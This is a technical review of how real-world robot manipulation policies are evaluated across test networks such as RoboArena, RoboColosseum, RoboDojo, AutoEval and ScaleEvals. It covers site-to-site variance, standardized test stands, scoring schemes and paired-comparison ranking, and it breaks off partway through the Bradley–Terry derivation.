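Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and standard deviation is its square root. Suppose repeated scores at any one site have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the sites' true averages have a standard deviation of 12 points. The variances add up to 25 + 144 = 169, so a single score from a randomly chosen site has a standard deviation of 13 points.

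The scheme suits robot policies in one respect, because every site can run an exact copy of a policy, whereas laboratories that compare measurements of steel need samples as nearly identical as possible. The robots, objects and rooms still differ between sites.

Repeatability is much easier to measure, because one site is enough. It is also easier to improve. Chen and colleagues fix the relative positions of arms, cameras and lights on RoboDojo's test stand to keep conditions consistent between sessions. But a score that is the same every time at one stand could still be quite different at another. ArmnetBench's developers ran each task at only one of their test stands, and they write that reproducibility between stands "remains unanswered".

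Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, split the variance in the same way for scenes instead of sites. Their scenes are random arrangements of doors and drawers in an IKEA shelf. If a robot tries each task $J$ times in each of $K$ scenes, the variance of its average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenes}} + B/J}{K}$$

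where $\sigma^2_{\text{scenes}}$ measures how much the robot's true success rate varies from scene to scene, and $B$ measures the chance variation in single attempts. More attempts per scene reduce only the second term. Even with endless repetition, a variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{scenes}}/K$ remains, and only more scenes can reduce it.

One study tested how the choice of scenes affects results, using 568 trials on two mobile robots, Spot and Stretch. When both robots opened drawers in the same scenes, Spot succeeded 93% of the time and Stretch 58%. Across different small sets of scenes, Spot's rate ranged from 65% to 100% and Stretch's from 51% to 71%, so comparing Spot's worst set with Stretch's best would have put Stretch ahead.

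The experiment shows how much the choice of scenes matters, but not how much the laboratory matters. Each robot stayed in its own laboratory with its own software, so the effect of the laboratory can't be separated from the effect of the robot. One researcher also built the shared scenes in both places, so the results don't include the variation that separate teams would have added.

### How many independent trials a network really has

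The same reasoning applies to a network's sites. Trials at one site share a robot, a room and often an evaluator, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Let $r$ be the correlation between the results of two trials at the same site, which equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between sites. If $N$ trials are spread evenly over the sites, with $m$ at each, and a single trial has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is

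$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

Independent trials would give just $\sigma^2/N$. The network's trials are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

The effective number of trials is the total number of trials when $r$ is 0. It falls to the number of sites when $r$ is 1, because all the trials at a site then have the same result.

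If $r = 0.05$, a policy that succeeds half the time overall has a true success rate that varies between sites with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. In that case, 1,000 trials at 10 sites are equivalent to about 168 independent trials, and the margin of error is about 7.6 points either way. The same 1,000 trials spread over 100 sites are equivalent to about 690, with a margin of about 3.7 points. With only 10 sites, the effective number can never exceed 200, however many trials the evaluators run.

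The value 0.05 is an assumption, and published results indicate the true value only roughly. If RB2's 20% gap in pouring meant 20 percentage points, the standard deviation between its two laboratories would be about 14 points, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.08 for a task with a success rate near 50%. This estimate uses only two laboratories and ignores the effects of chance and separate training. Nguyen and colleagues did not report $r$, but they split RoboColosseum's sites into random halves and found that the two halves ordered about 85% of model pairs the same way on the Franka and the two-armed YAM, but only 59% on the SO-101, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

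Trials that share a starting position can be far more alike than this. The T-shirt results of Kress-Gazit and colleagues imply a correlation above 0.5 for their first policy and at least 0.3 for their second. These figures come from five positions in one laboratory, so they don't directly measure differences between sites. But if the evaluators at each site always use a few favourite positions, some of this similarity will show up as a difference between sites and raise $r$.

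RoboColosseum has 5,699 comparisons from 124 sites, or about 46 per site. If the correlation between results at the same site were 0.05, these comparisons would give about as much information as 1,750 independent ones, or less if some sites ran many more than others. The true correlation may be lower because both policies in a comparison face the same conditions, so much of the site's effect cancels out, except where it hurts only one of them.

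With few sites, even the correction for clustering is uncertain. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robot tasks, has a similar problem because each job in a run starts from the state the previous job left. Its developers warn that treating the jobs as independent would understate the uncertainty, and that the usual statistical corrections can be unreliable with few runs. The same warning applies to RoboArena, because its seven institutions give little information about how much institutions vary, however many trials each contributes.

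## What is kept the same between sites

Two laboratories running the mug task can use the same mug, coaster, starting positions, robot, cameras and lamps. Each thing they keep the same removes one reason for their scores to differ, but also removes some of the variety that a general policy will encounter in use. Test networks differ in how much of that variety they give up.

The amount kept the same between sites ranges from almost everything in RoboDojo to little beyond the robot in RoboArena. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another strict design, a cheap test stand that any laboratory can build and use without a central host. From most to least standardized, the order is roughly as follows.

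| Arrangement | Robot and cameras | Lighting | Task and objects | Starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Same stand | Same | Same | Stored layouts |
| VLA-REPLICA | Same parts, aligned by the builder | Same light box | Same | Reference images |
| RoboChallenge | Same fleet | Varies from day to day | Same | Reference images |
| ManipulationNet | Each team's own | Each team's own | Same kit | Set by a written protocol |
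| RoboColosseum, Fine-tune Track | Same specification for each robot type | May vary | Same | Vary within limits |
| RoboArena | Same specification | Varies | Evaluator's choice | Matched within each pair |
| RoboColosseum, Open Track | Same specification for each robot type | Varies | Evaluator's choice | Matched within each pair |

ManipulationNet is hard to place in this order because it specifies its pegs and holes to a fraction of a millimetre but lets each team use any robot.

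### Test stands that laboratories can copy

The rigid frame of RoboDojo's stand keeps the hardware in place, and the software stores an image of each starting layout. Before every trial, the evaluator sees this image as a transparent layer over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. This process, which Chen and colleagues call replaying a layout, means that a policy tested in July starts from the same positions as one tested in May.

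Huang and colleagues apply the same idea at a much lower price, with parts that cost about $1,050, not counting the computer that runs the policy. The parts include an SO-101 arm for about $200, a depth camera for about $425, a webcam for the wrist, a set of objects and a photographer's light box 81 centimetres across. A new laboratory sets up the stand in four steps.

1. The builder sets up the arm inside the light box, whose lamps give similar white light in any room.
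2. The builder adjusts both cameras until their live pictures match pictures from the original stand. A printed marker beside the arm helps with the final adjustment, because software can compute the camera's position and angle from it.
3. The builder calibrates the arm.
4. Before each trial, the evaluator matches the objects to a reference image of one of 90 test scenes.

Calibration is necessary because owners assemble SO-101 arms themselves from 3D-printed parts, and the same motor command can leave two arms in different poses. Each motor accepts a number from 0 to 4095. The builder holds the arm in a standard L shape and records each motor's number, $a_{\text{offset}}$, then moves each joint to its limits and records $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$. The policy outputs a joint position $u$ on a scale from −180 to 180 that all the arms share. Software converts it into a command for the particular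 motor:

$$a = a_{\text{offset}} + \frac{u}{180}\cdot\frac{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}{2}$$

Suppose one arm has an offset of 2,048 and another has 2,148, and the joint covers 2,000 steps on both. If the policy outputs 90, the first motor receives 2,548 and the second 2,648, and both joints move to the same angle. The formula cannot correct for loose gears or a slightly bent part.

### A test of a rebuilt stand

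Huang and colleagues checked whether a second stand reproduces the scores of the first. Someone with no experience of the project followed the instructions to build the second stand at a different location, with its own light box, cameras and arm. The researchers then ran four of their trained policies on it, using five tasks with familiar objects and three with objects in new colours. They ran each policy five times per task.

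| Success rate | ACT | SmolVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects, original stand | 28% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Familiar objects, rebuilt stand | 32% | 44% | 48% | 68% |
| New colours, original stand | 20% | 60% | 67% | 73% |
| New colours, rebuilt stand | 20% | 53% | 60% | 67% |

No score changed by more than two trials, and the four policies ranked in the same order. In total, the policies succeeded in 82 of 160 trials on the original stand and 78 of 160 on the rebuilt one. The rebuilt stand may not have caused the small drop. Huang and colleagues chose the tasks with the highest success rates on the original stand, and some of those rates were probably high by luck, so a slight fall would be likely even if they had repeated the trials in the same light box.

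The result is encouraging, but it can't rule out a moderate difference. With 160 trials on each stand, the difference between the two overall success rates has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the margin is more than twice as large for a single policy on the familiar tasks. One rebuild also can't show how much ten rebuilds would vary. Small errors in a rebuilt stand should matter most on precise tasks, but the test left out block stacking, where a slightly inaccurate grasp makes the block slip. Including it would have shown little, though, because policies rarely succeeded at it.

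### Reference images without fixed lighting

RoboChallenge's robots are all in one place, so nobody has to rebuild the setup, but evaluators still have to put the objects back. Yakefu and colleagues introduced reference images after finding that where evaluators chose to place the objects could distort the scores. They keep some of the recorded demonstrations out of the released training data. Before a trial, the software lays the first image from one of these recordings over the live camera picture. The evaluator moves the objects until they match the image and checks other things, such as the position of the table. Evaluators don't need to know the task well to do this, so it is easier to add staff.

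Yakefu and colleagues do not correct for changes in daylight or camera drift, because they do not think robot research should depend on reproducing a scene's appearance precisely. That is reasonable for a fleet in one building, where conditions vary only modestly. It would be riskier for stands in different countries, and both RoboDojo and VLA-REPLICA use fixed lighting.

Camera drift can lead evaluators to misplace objects, because an overlay shows where objects belong relative to the camera, while the arm reaches for them from its own base. If a camera shift moves the view of the table by five millimetres, an evaluator who matches the picture perfectly will put every object five millimetres from its original place. The evaluator may notice that the table edge no longer lines up, but a small shift is easy to miss. RoboDojo's rigid frame and the marker beside VLA-REPLICA's arm guard against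 this.

### Identical objects for any robot

ManipulationNet's first release had two tasks, fitting pegs into holes and arranging blocks. Chen and colleagues, who designed them, prefer short tasks that each require one kind of skill, because a failure then has a clear cause. They also want each task to have several levels of difficulty, so that it stays useful as robots improve.

The peg task tests physical precision. The kit contains stainless steel pegs in five shapes, from highly symmetrical to highly asymmetrical, and a board with four holes for each shape, with clearances of 3 mm, 1 mm, 0.1 mm and 0.02 mm. The board is transparent acrylic, which lets judges see the peg going in and makes the holes harder for the robot's cameras to find.

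1. The team sets up a separate camera with a clear view of the whole workspace.
2. Before the robot starts, the team shows the pegs to this camera, according to ManipulationNet's *Local Test*, a page of its user guide.
3. The robot tries the holes in a fixed order.
4. An AI system scores how well the robot did as the holes became smaller, and experts check the score, according to NIST's *Spotlight* (2026). Published baseline scores are percentages of the maximum for the task.

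The kits differ slightly. The board's manufacturing tolerance is up to 0.02 mm, as large as the tightest clearance, so the tightest holes could be harder on one board than on another. The same error hardly matters for a hole with 3 mm of clearance.

The block task is physically easy so that failures point to a problem with understanding. The kit has 50 blocks, ten in each of five colours, all with the same shape, size and material. The team marks one area of the table for the supply of blocks and another for building. During the attempt, the server sends instructions of three kinds:

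- *Words* can ask for something as simple as a straight line of blocks or for a three-dimensional structure.
- *A picture* shows an arrangement to copy, sometimes from an angle that hides part of it.
- *A picture with words* adds a condition, such as building a similar arrangement in another colour. In the harder cases the robot also has to work out which hidden blocks hold the structure up.

Chen and colleagues also describe a grasping task that combines a standard set of objects with an overlay showing where to place them. Each team puts a printed marker on the table, and the software uses it to draw the required layout of five everyday objects as it should appear in that team's camera view. A single reference photograph would not suit every team because their cameras are in different places. The objects may be far apart, close together or stacked. The score covers the share of objects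 removed, the share of grasps that succeed and the time taken.

Because each team brings its own robot, the scores are more useful to a factory that wants to buy a whole system than to a developer. If one team fits 15 pegs and another fits 10, the better result may come from a better policy, a stiffer arm or a sharper camera.

### A fixed robot with a free choice of task

RoboArena makes the opposite choice, with the DROID setup at every site and almost everything else left to the evaluator.

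RoboColosseum combines strict and free testing. Nguyen and colleagues fix the camera arrangement and the input and output formats for each robot type, then run two tracks with different rules.

| | Fine-tune Track | Open Track |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the task | Same 100 demonstrations for every policy | None allowed |
| Fixed | Instruction, objects, success and progress criteria, time limit and site, all written on a task card | Robot, instruction, objects, initial setup and time limit, but only within a comparison |
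| Free | Training method and duration; object positions and surroundings within the limits of the card | Task, objects and surroundings from one comparison to the next |
| Trials | 25 per policy and task | One per policy in each comparison |

The Fine-tune Track does not standardize the training method because policies with different designs need different methods. Each policy is trained with its developer's published recipe, so a low score may reflect the recipe as well as the policy itself.

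The task card also names the site, and operators record the demonstrations there with the same robot. A Fine-tune score therefore describes performance only at the site where the policy's training data was collected, even though RoboColosseum has 124 sites. The Open Track provides variety because every comparison uses a different task, but this also means nobody can check a particular result against a repeat.

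### Stability and fairness

A simple model shows how a paired design can give fairness (the order of the policies holds) without stability (each policy gets the same score again). Suppose the score of policy $p$ in session $s$ is

$$X_{p,s} = a_p + c_s + e_{p,s}$$

where $a_p$ is the policy's average score, $c_s$ is the effect of that session's conditions on every policy, and $e_{p,s}$ is chance. Policy A averages 70 and policy B averages 60. On a bad day, the conditions cost both of them 20 points. If A has its test on the bad day and B on a normal one, A gets about 50 and B about 60, which is the wrong order. If both have their tests on the same day, the difference is

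$$X_{A,s} - X_{B,s} = a_A - a_B + e_{A,s} - e_{B,s}$$

The term $c_s$ no longer appears. Apart from chance, A leads by ten points on both good and bad days, even though each policy's own score varies.

Perfect stability would guarantee fairness, because each policy would always get the same score. Yakefu and colleagues consider it unattainable, since trials run close together share the time of day, the weather and other conditions that nobody fully controls. They therefore propose two procedures. The *benchmark protocol* uses reference images to make individual scores as stable as possible. The *comparative protocol* aims at fairness instead:

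1. The evaluator prepares the scene.
2. The software picks one of the policies at random and runs it.
3. The evaluator watches the trial without knowing which policy it is.

RoboChallenge offered only the benchmark protocol at its launch and reserved the comparative protocol for possible competitions. The comparative protocol prevents evaluators from giving easy scenes to a policy they favour. One policy can still get easier scenes than another by chance, especially in a short series. RoboArena and RoboColosseum's Open Track reduce this problem by running both policies on the same scene.

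Yakefu and colleagues go further and say that the evaluator cannot change the order of the policies if one is better than another. This is true only if each scene helps or hurts all policies about equally. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time when a box is on the left and 30% when it is on the right, while policy B succeeds 65% of the time on either side. If the box is on each side equally often, B wins by 65% to 60%. Blinding the evaluator prevents favouritism, but an evaluator who puts the box on the left in four trials out of five will still measure about 78% for A and rank it first.

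If a test is fair to all policies but its conditions change over time, you can't directly compare a new policy's score with last year's scores. Someone has to run an old policy again under today's conditions.

### The argument over fixed scenes

Keeping the scene fixed lets researchers change one thing and see its effect. Huang and colleagues trained their policies on particular colours and numbers of repetitions, then changed these while keeping the table, arm and lighting the same. On five tasks, three of their VLAs (SmolVLA, π0 and π0.5) together succeeded in 36 of 75 trials with familiar objects and 34 of 75 with changed ones, which were mostly in new colours. On three tasks that involve repeating an action, the same policies succeeded in 10 of 45 trials when the required number of repetitions was in the training data and 4 of 45 when it was not. The second drop could be chance, but some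 policies kept shaking a pepper pot and never put it down, which fits a failure to count. Some tests changed the colour and the number together, so the two effects cannot be fully separated.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that such experiments are much harder in RoboArena, where evaluators choose their own tasks. Researchers can sort the trials afterward, for example by type of task, but the groups will differ in other ways too. Nguyen and colleagues warn that in their own Open Track, differences in success between groups of tasks may partly reflect which tasks and robots each group contains.

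Critics of fixed scenes usually object that they measure a small part of what a general policy should do. RoboChallenge's reference images come from the same set of recordings as its training data, so its scores mostly measure performance in familiar arrangements. Developers may also *overfit*, which means improving a policy on the test scenes without improving it elsewhere. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report that they have not seen it happen. However, they had tested only five policies at the time, two of them trained by their own team, so developers had little competitive pressure to overfit.

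Supporters of fixed scenes have taken several measures that should expose policies that have merely learned a few object positions. RoboDojo publishes its main layouts for anyone to inspect, but also checks submitted policies on hidden ones. ManipulationNet sends its block instructions only when an attempt is under way. Huang and colleagues plotted where objects had been in the demonstrations and put some test objects in places that the demonstrations rarely covered. These measures do much less to address the narrow range of test conditions, because a hidden layout on the same table under the same lamps cannot show that a policy fails in a dim kitchen.

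Supporters of free choice accept that nobody can repeat their scores exactly, but argue that a ranking needs only a fair comparison. They have some direct evidence. RoboArena's ranking and one from conventional fixed testing at a single site were each compared with a ranking based on far more trials, and RoboArena's was closer. The difference between the rankings on RoboColosseum's two tracks doesn't support either side, because only one track allows fine-tuning, which could by itself change the order.

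Fixed scenes are clearly better for finding out why a policy fails, or whether this year's version is better than last year's. Showing that a policy works in unfamiliar places requires testing it in unfamiliar places. A network could get much of the benefit of both by storing a few layouts at each of many different sites and recreating them for every policy, since an overlay needs only a camera and a picture. Each site would have to keep the same objects and camera position for months, which is easy in a laboratory and much harder in a food court.

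## Who resets, watches and scores the trials

Someone has to reset the scene before the next trial, for example by taking a mug off a coaster. The same person usually starts the policy, watches the arm in case it does damage and scores the trial. Zhou and colleagues regard this labour as a key bottleneck in real-world testing.

The pace of testing varies widely. Chen and colleagues ran all 180 of π0.5's trials on RoboDojo's robots in 202 minutes, including resets, or about 53 trials an hour. Ten attempts at taking Lego apart took 5.7 minutes, while ten at preparing food took 24. Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleEvals* that NVIDIA runs 14.8 trials an hour when one operator per robot resets the scenes and grades the results.

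Work outside the laboratory is slower. In 41 days, the 30 operators hired by Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 paired comparisons and nearly 2,500 trials of fine-tuned policies. That is about 340 trials a day, or only about 11 per operator if all 30 worked every day. Preparation probably took much of the time, since every comparison used a new task built from whatever objects were available.

### Scoring by people

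The success rate is the simplest score, but Yakefu and colleagues found it too coarse for RoboChallenge. A policy can do most of a hard task and fail at the last step, or complete an easy task very clumsily. So they divide each task into stages worth ten points in total. The stages for opening a drawer are as follows.

| Stage | Points | Needed for success |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches the drawer | 2 | Yes |
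| The gripper turns towards the handle | 3 | Yes |
| The arm pulls the drawer open | 4 | Yes |
| The arm returns to its starting position | 1 | No |

The evaluator takes off half a point for each retry, for example when the gripper misses the handle and goes back for it. The trial ends early if the score for a stage falls below zero or if more than four retries in a row fail.

A failed trial can score higher than a successful one. If a policy needs four retries at each of the three required stages, then opens the drawer and leaves the arm where it is, it scores 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 points and the trial is a success. A policy that goes straight to the drawer, turns the gripper correctly and then loses its grip on the handle scores 5 points and fails.

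RoboChallenge's results include similar cases. π0 never opened the drawer in ten trials but scored 50 points out of 100, which is what it would get for reaching the drawer and turning the gripper every time. In the dishcloth-folding task, π0.5 succeeded twice and scored 24 points, while π0 never succeeded and scored 32. π0.5 is the better choice for someone who wants the dishcloth folded, but a developer deciding which policy to train further might learn more from the points. Ten trials are few for either purpose.

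Nguyen and colleagues give every criterion equal weight. Suppose a task has $K$ criteria and a policy meets $s_n$ of them in trial $n$. Over $N$ trials, the progress score (PS) and success rate (SR) are

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{s_n}{K}, \qquad \text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{trial } n \text{ succeeds}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

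The mug task has four criteria and 25 trials, so a policy can earn up to 100 points. MolmoAct2 earned 86, including 56 from its 14 successful trials. Its 11 failures earned the other 30, or nearly three each, so most of them happened at or near the coaster. Two other policies, G0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, had a progress score of 35%, but GR00T succeeded three times and G0.5 never did.

Progress scores are most useful when no policy succeeds. On RoboColosseum's humanoid robot, five policies failed every trial of every task, yet their average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. The meaning of these scores depends on the criteria used. The task of carrying a box to a table has seven criteria, and the first two are walking forward and squatting down. The best policy scored 26% on this task, an average of 1.8 criteria per trial, and could have done so while rarely touching the box.

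A safety stop sets $s_n$ to zero, whatever the policy had achieved by then. If evaluators abandon a task altogether, the trials they never ran also count as zeros. They stopped testing GR00T N1.7 on a microwave task after nine trials, so 16 of its 25 zeros come from trials that did not take place. This rule rightly penalises dangerous policies, but it also mixes safety with skill, so the score alone doesn't show whether a low-scoring policy lacked skill or behaved unsafely.

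Evaluators can also disagree about the same trial. At RoboDojo, three evaluators independently score each recorded trial under a double-blind protocol, so they don't know whose policy they are watching. The trial's score is the average of the three. Averaging reduces the effect of one lenient evaluator, but it can't correct a vague criterion that all three interpret generously. Scoring one policy this way takes 540 separate judgements. Chen and colleagues publish the videos and scores of leaderboard entries, and submitters can appeal if they think a score is wrong.

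Chen and colleagues repeated all the trials three times for three of their policies, and the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. This is reassuring about the whole procedure, including scoring. But these policies succeeded in only about 4% to 13% of their trials on the leaderboard, which left little room for variation.

### AutoEval: automatic scoring and resets

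Zhou and colleagues built AutoEval to do nearly all of the evaluator's work. A test proceeds in six steps.

1. The submitter chooses a task on a web page and enters the address of a policy server. The job joins a queue, and AutoEval runs jobs in the order in which they arrive.
2. The policy controls the arm for a fixed number of steps, such as 70 for the drawer.
3. A *success classifier* takes the final camera image and a question, such as whether the drawer is open, and outputs yes or no.
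4. A *reset policy* undoes the result, for example by closing the drawer or taking a plastic eggplant out of a sink. Another classifier checks the scene, and the reset policy tries again if necessary.
5. If several resets in a row fail, or a motor does not recover after a restart, AutoEval sends a message to a person on call.
6. At the end, the submitter receives videos, the success rate and a record of motor failures and human interventions.

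The classifier is a general model for images and text that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on about 1,000 pictures of the scene, which take less than ten minutes to collect. The reset policy is usually a VLA fine-tuned on 50 to 100 demonstrations of resetting, although a fixed script is enough for closing a drawer. Zhou and colleagues don't use either component until it works correctly more than 95% of the time. Adding a new task takes up to three hours of human work.

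To check AutoEval's results, Zhou and colleagues compared them with human-run tests of six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials of each policy on each task. The correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The two methods seldom ranked the policies differently, and when they did, the policies usually had similar success rates.

AutoEval's errors mostly inflated the number of successes. Of the 30 combinations of policy and task, it recorded more successes than the human-run test in ten, fewer in two and the same number in 18. Overall, it recorded 408 successes in 1,500 trials, compared with 379 in the human-run tests. The largest gap was for Open π0, an open-source reproduction of π0, on folding a cloth. AutoEval recorded 12 successes out of 50 and the human-run test only 3, which moved Open π0 from fourth to second place on that task.

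One gap of that size among 30 could be chance, but failed resets are also a plausible source of extra successes. An inspection of 50 other trials, in which Open π0 had to put the eggplant in the sink, found three where the reset had failed and AutoEval wrongly recorded a success. If the eggplant is still in the sink when the next trial starts, the policy can appear to succeed without doing anything. A person can catch most such errors afterwards, since looking through 50 trials takes one or two minutes.

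In a 24-hour automated run, one robot completed about 850 trials and needed human help three times, usually to move an object or the arm. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a day of automated testing takes about three minutes of human time, compared with 16 hours for the same number of trials by hand. The estimate excludes setting up the task, but that takes less time than the first day of automated testing saves. The robot stops while it waits for help, so if help takes half an hour to arrive by day and eight hours at night, the robot works for about 19 of the 24 hours.

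Continuous testing also strains the hardware. In nine consecutive runs of 50 trials, Open π0's success rate stayed roughly level for about eight hours and then fell. The researchers attribute the drop to overheating motors in the arm, which costs less than $3,500. The robots now rest for 20 minutes every six hours. When Zhou and colleagues retested two policies after two months and about 200 hours of operation, no result had changed by more than 3 successes out of 50.

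When a robot hits part of the scene too hard, one of its motors often shuts down. AutoEval leaves the interrupted trial out of the success rate and runs it again. This keeps a policy from losing points because of a cheap motor, but it also gives a rough policy another attempt each time it hits a drawer hard enough to shut down a motor. Submitters should therefore read the record of motor failures alongside the success rate.

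AutoEval works best for testing many policies on the same few tasks, because every new task needs its own classifier and reset policy. At three hours per task, preparing RoboColosseum's 5,699 open tasks would take about 17,000 hours, far longer than running them by hand. AutoEval also outputs only success or failure.

### ScaleEvals: testing without resets

ScaleEvals, which Sandhu and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids this problem by never resetting the scene. If a policy leaves a marker in a cup, the next task starts with the marker in the cup.

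One AI model writes the tasks. It takes the current camera image, a list of the objects and a record of earlier tasks, and outputs an instruction that the robot should be able to carry out. It also writes two to four yes-or-no questions for scoring, with weights that add up to one. For placing a marker in a cup, the questions might be whether the robot grasped the marker, whether it lifted the marker and whether the marker ended up in the cup. Automatic checks reject tasks that involve missing objects or unsafe movements.

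After the trial, Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, scores the video. It receives selected frames and one question at a time, without the original instruction or the other questions. The progress score is the sum of the weights of the questions answered yes. Neither model needs task-specific training, so an operator can create new tasks just by changing the objects on the table. Acrylic barriers keep the objects within the robot's reach, and the system messages an operator if the arm has a hardware problem.

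Sandhu and colleagues ran more than 3,000 trials in this way, on Franka arms in the DROID setup and on a two-armed YAM robot. The table compares their figures with those of the other systems.

| Test | Trials per hour on one robot | Human time at the robot per 100 trials | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 53 | About 1 hour 50 minutes | Three people |
| Manual testing at NVIDIA | 14.8 | 4 hours | One person |
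| AutoEval | 35 | Less than a minute | Model, success or failure |
| ScaleEvals | 23.0 | 5 minutes | Model, progress |

The hourly rates depend heavily on task length, so they do not show that RoboDojo's evaluators are more efficient than NVIDIA's. RoboDojo's figure for human time also excludes scoring. Comparing ScaleEvals with manual testing at NVIDIA is more informative, because both used general policies on varied table tasks in the same organisation.

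People checked 1,454 of Gemini's answers, from 525 randomly chosen trials, and agreed with 90.7% of them. But the published error rates imply that the human graders answered yes to only about 18% of the questions, so a program that always answered no would have agreed with them about 82% of the time. When Gemini answered yes, the graders agreed only two times in three. Errors were most common in tasks that involved turning things or moving hinged parts, and when the camera could not show whether the gripper was touching an object.

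When people corrected Gemini's answers, the progress scores of all five policies fell and their order stayed the same. Scores like Gemini's can help to rank policies, but they overstate how much of a task a robot can do.

Sandhu and colleagues also compared the ScaleEvals ranking with a separate manual test of 20 tasks, in which people reset the scenes and graded about 40 trials per policy. ScaleEvals used 350 per policy. The correlation was 0.94, and the two methods disagreed only on the order of the bottom two policies. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the comparison covered only five policies. The manual results also leave the order of another pair unclear. The summary lists π0.5 ahead of GR00T N1.7, at 45.0% to 43.9%, but the results for individual tasks average 41% for π0.5 and 44% for GR00T. DreamZero came first by both methods, and its developers include the two leaders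 of the ScaleEvals project, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the comparison.

The scores differed much more than the rankings did. DreamZero fully completed 13.1% of its tasks in ScaleEvals and 31.6% in the manual test. The tasks were different, which may account for much of the gap. For instance, the manual test included folding a towel, while ScaleEvals excludes folding, pouring liquids and pressing buttons.

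In another test, the researchers used results for particular actions and objects to predict how three policies would rank on ten new instructions. They fixed the predictions before running 240 trials, and nine of the ten rankings were correct, compared with about one in six expected from guessing. However, five instructions involved placing or sliding objects and five involved turning them by 90 degrees, and the predicted ranking was the same within each group. The result is therefore closer to two successful predictions, each checked on several objects, than to nine independent ones. Gemini also graded these trials, including the turning tasks on which it is less reliable.

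Without resets, a policy also affects its own later tasks. One that keeps pushing objects against the barriers will face more awkward scenes than one that leaves them in the middle of the table. ScaleEvals compares trials with similar tasks, objects and difficulty to reduce this effect, but Sandhu and colleagues accept that some of it remains. They recommend using the system to screen policies before a controlled manual test, which seems the right use for it.

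### Scoring published videos

If a network publishes its videos, anyone can score the trials again without a robot. *Leaderboard* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for RoboChallenge's 30 table tasks, with ten trials per task for each policy. It uses Robo-Dopamine, a *process reward model* (PRM), which estimates from video how far a task has advanced at each moment. The scores describe how often a policy finished the task, how far it got, how well it carried out the task and how it failed.

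This detail can distinguish trials that receive the same human score. Two policies might each earn 5 points for failing to open the drawer, although one lost its grip at once and the other pulled the drawer halfway out. An estimate for every moment of the video should show the difference without anyone rerunning the trials.

It is unclear how far to trust these estimates. The leaderboard, last updated on 20 March 2026, gives no error rate for Robo-Dopamine, and Ji and colleagues invite others to contribute stronger models. RoboChallenge's evaluators scored the same trials, so researchers could compare the two sets of scores. Gemini's record in ScaleEvals is a reason to do so before relying on the new scores, although Robo-Dopamine is a different model and may make different mistakes. Video scoring also can't correct a biased trial. If the evaluator put the box where the policy usually succeeds,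 even a perfect grader will record a success.

### Evaluation credits and paid evaluators

Even with automatic grading, people still have a lot of work to do, especially at sites such as food courts, where they have to set up and watch the robot and its objects. RoboArena gets some of this labour through an exchange in which laboratories earn evaluation credits by running comparisons of other teams' policies, then use them for tests of their own. Sponsored budgets supplement the exchange.

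A credit exchange needs no central payroll, and laboratories that contribute more work can request more tests. It suits a university group that already owns a robot in the DROID setup, but a team without one cannot earn credits this way and has to rely on a sponsor. If every comparison earns the same credit, evaluators have a reason to choose a 20-second mug task over clearing a whole table, which would affect what the ranking measures.

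Nguyen and colleagues hire full-time evaluators instead and plan to add more as demand grows. Paid staff can keep to a schedule and practise the same procedure every day, but they work for the organisation that publishes the ranking. RoboArena's institutions are not fully neutral either, since some may be testing their own policies.

A grant from Singapore's National Robotics Programme currently funds RoboColosseum. The project has pledged 10,000 hours of free evaluation, shared among its academic partners. If these are operators' working hours, they equal about 42 eight-hour days for a staff of 30, roughly the size of the first study. At that study's pace, they would provide about 14,000 trials. That is enough to test about 28 policies on all 20 fine-tuning tasks, at 500 trials per policy.

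## How paired trials become a ranking

RoboArena and RoboColosseum's Open Track compare policies two at a time on tasks that evaluators choose. A statistical model then combines hundreds or thousands of these results into one ranking. RB2 instead pooled a finished ranking from each laboratory.

### From request to vote

In RoboArena's *blind paired comparison*, an evaluator requests two policies and receives a random pair without their names. The evaluator runs policy A until it finishes or time runs out, restores the starting setup as closely as possible, and then runs policy B.

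After both trials, the evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, votes for one of them and explains the vote in writing. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide what makes a policy better. In one comparison, both policies completed the task, but the evaluator preferred B because A dropped the object early and had to pick it up again. In another, both closed a drawer most of the way, but one was distracted by plastic food before it finished.

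The vote and the progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons. Sometimes the evaluator preferred one policy even though the scores were equal, and sometimes the evaluator voted for the policy with the lower score. Votes therefore reflect differences in speed and smoothness that progress scores don't capture. They also depend on taste, since one evaluator may prefer a fast arm and another a careful one. An experienced evaluator might also recognise a policy by how it moves, even with the names hidden.

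### The Bradley–Terry model

The simplest ranking would use the share of comparisons that each policy wins, but this is unfair to a policy that happens to meet strong opponents. The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, takes the opponents into account. It gives each policy a positive strength $s$ and assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win three times for every win by B. As a probability, this is

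$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

*RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that tests policies in simulated copies of real scenes, uses the model in this form. Atreya and colleagues write it with the logarithm of the strength, $\theta = \ln s$, which they call log-ability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $s_A$ gives

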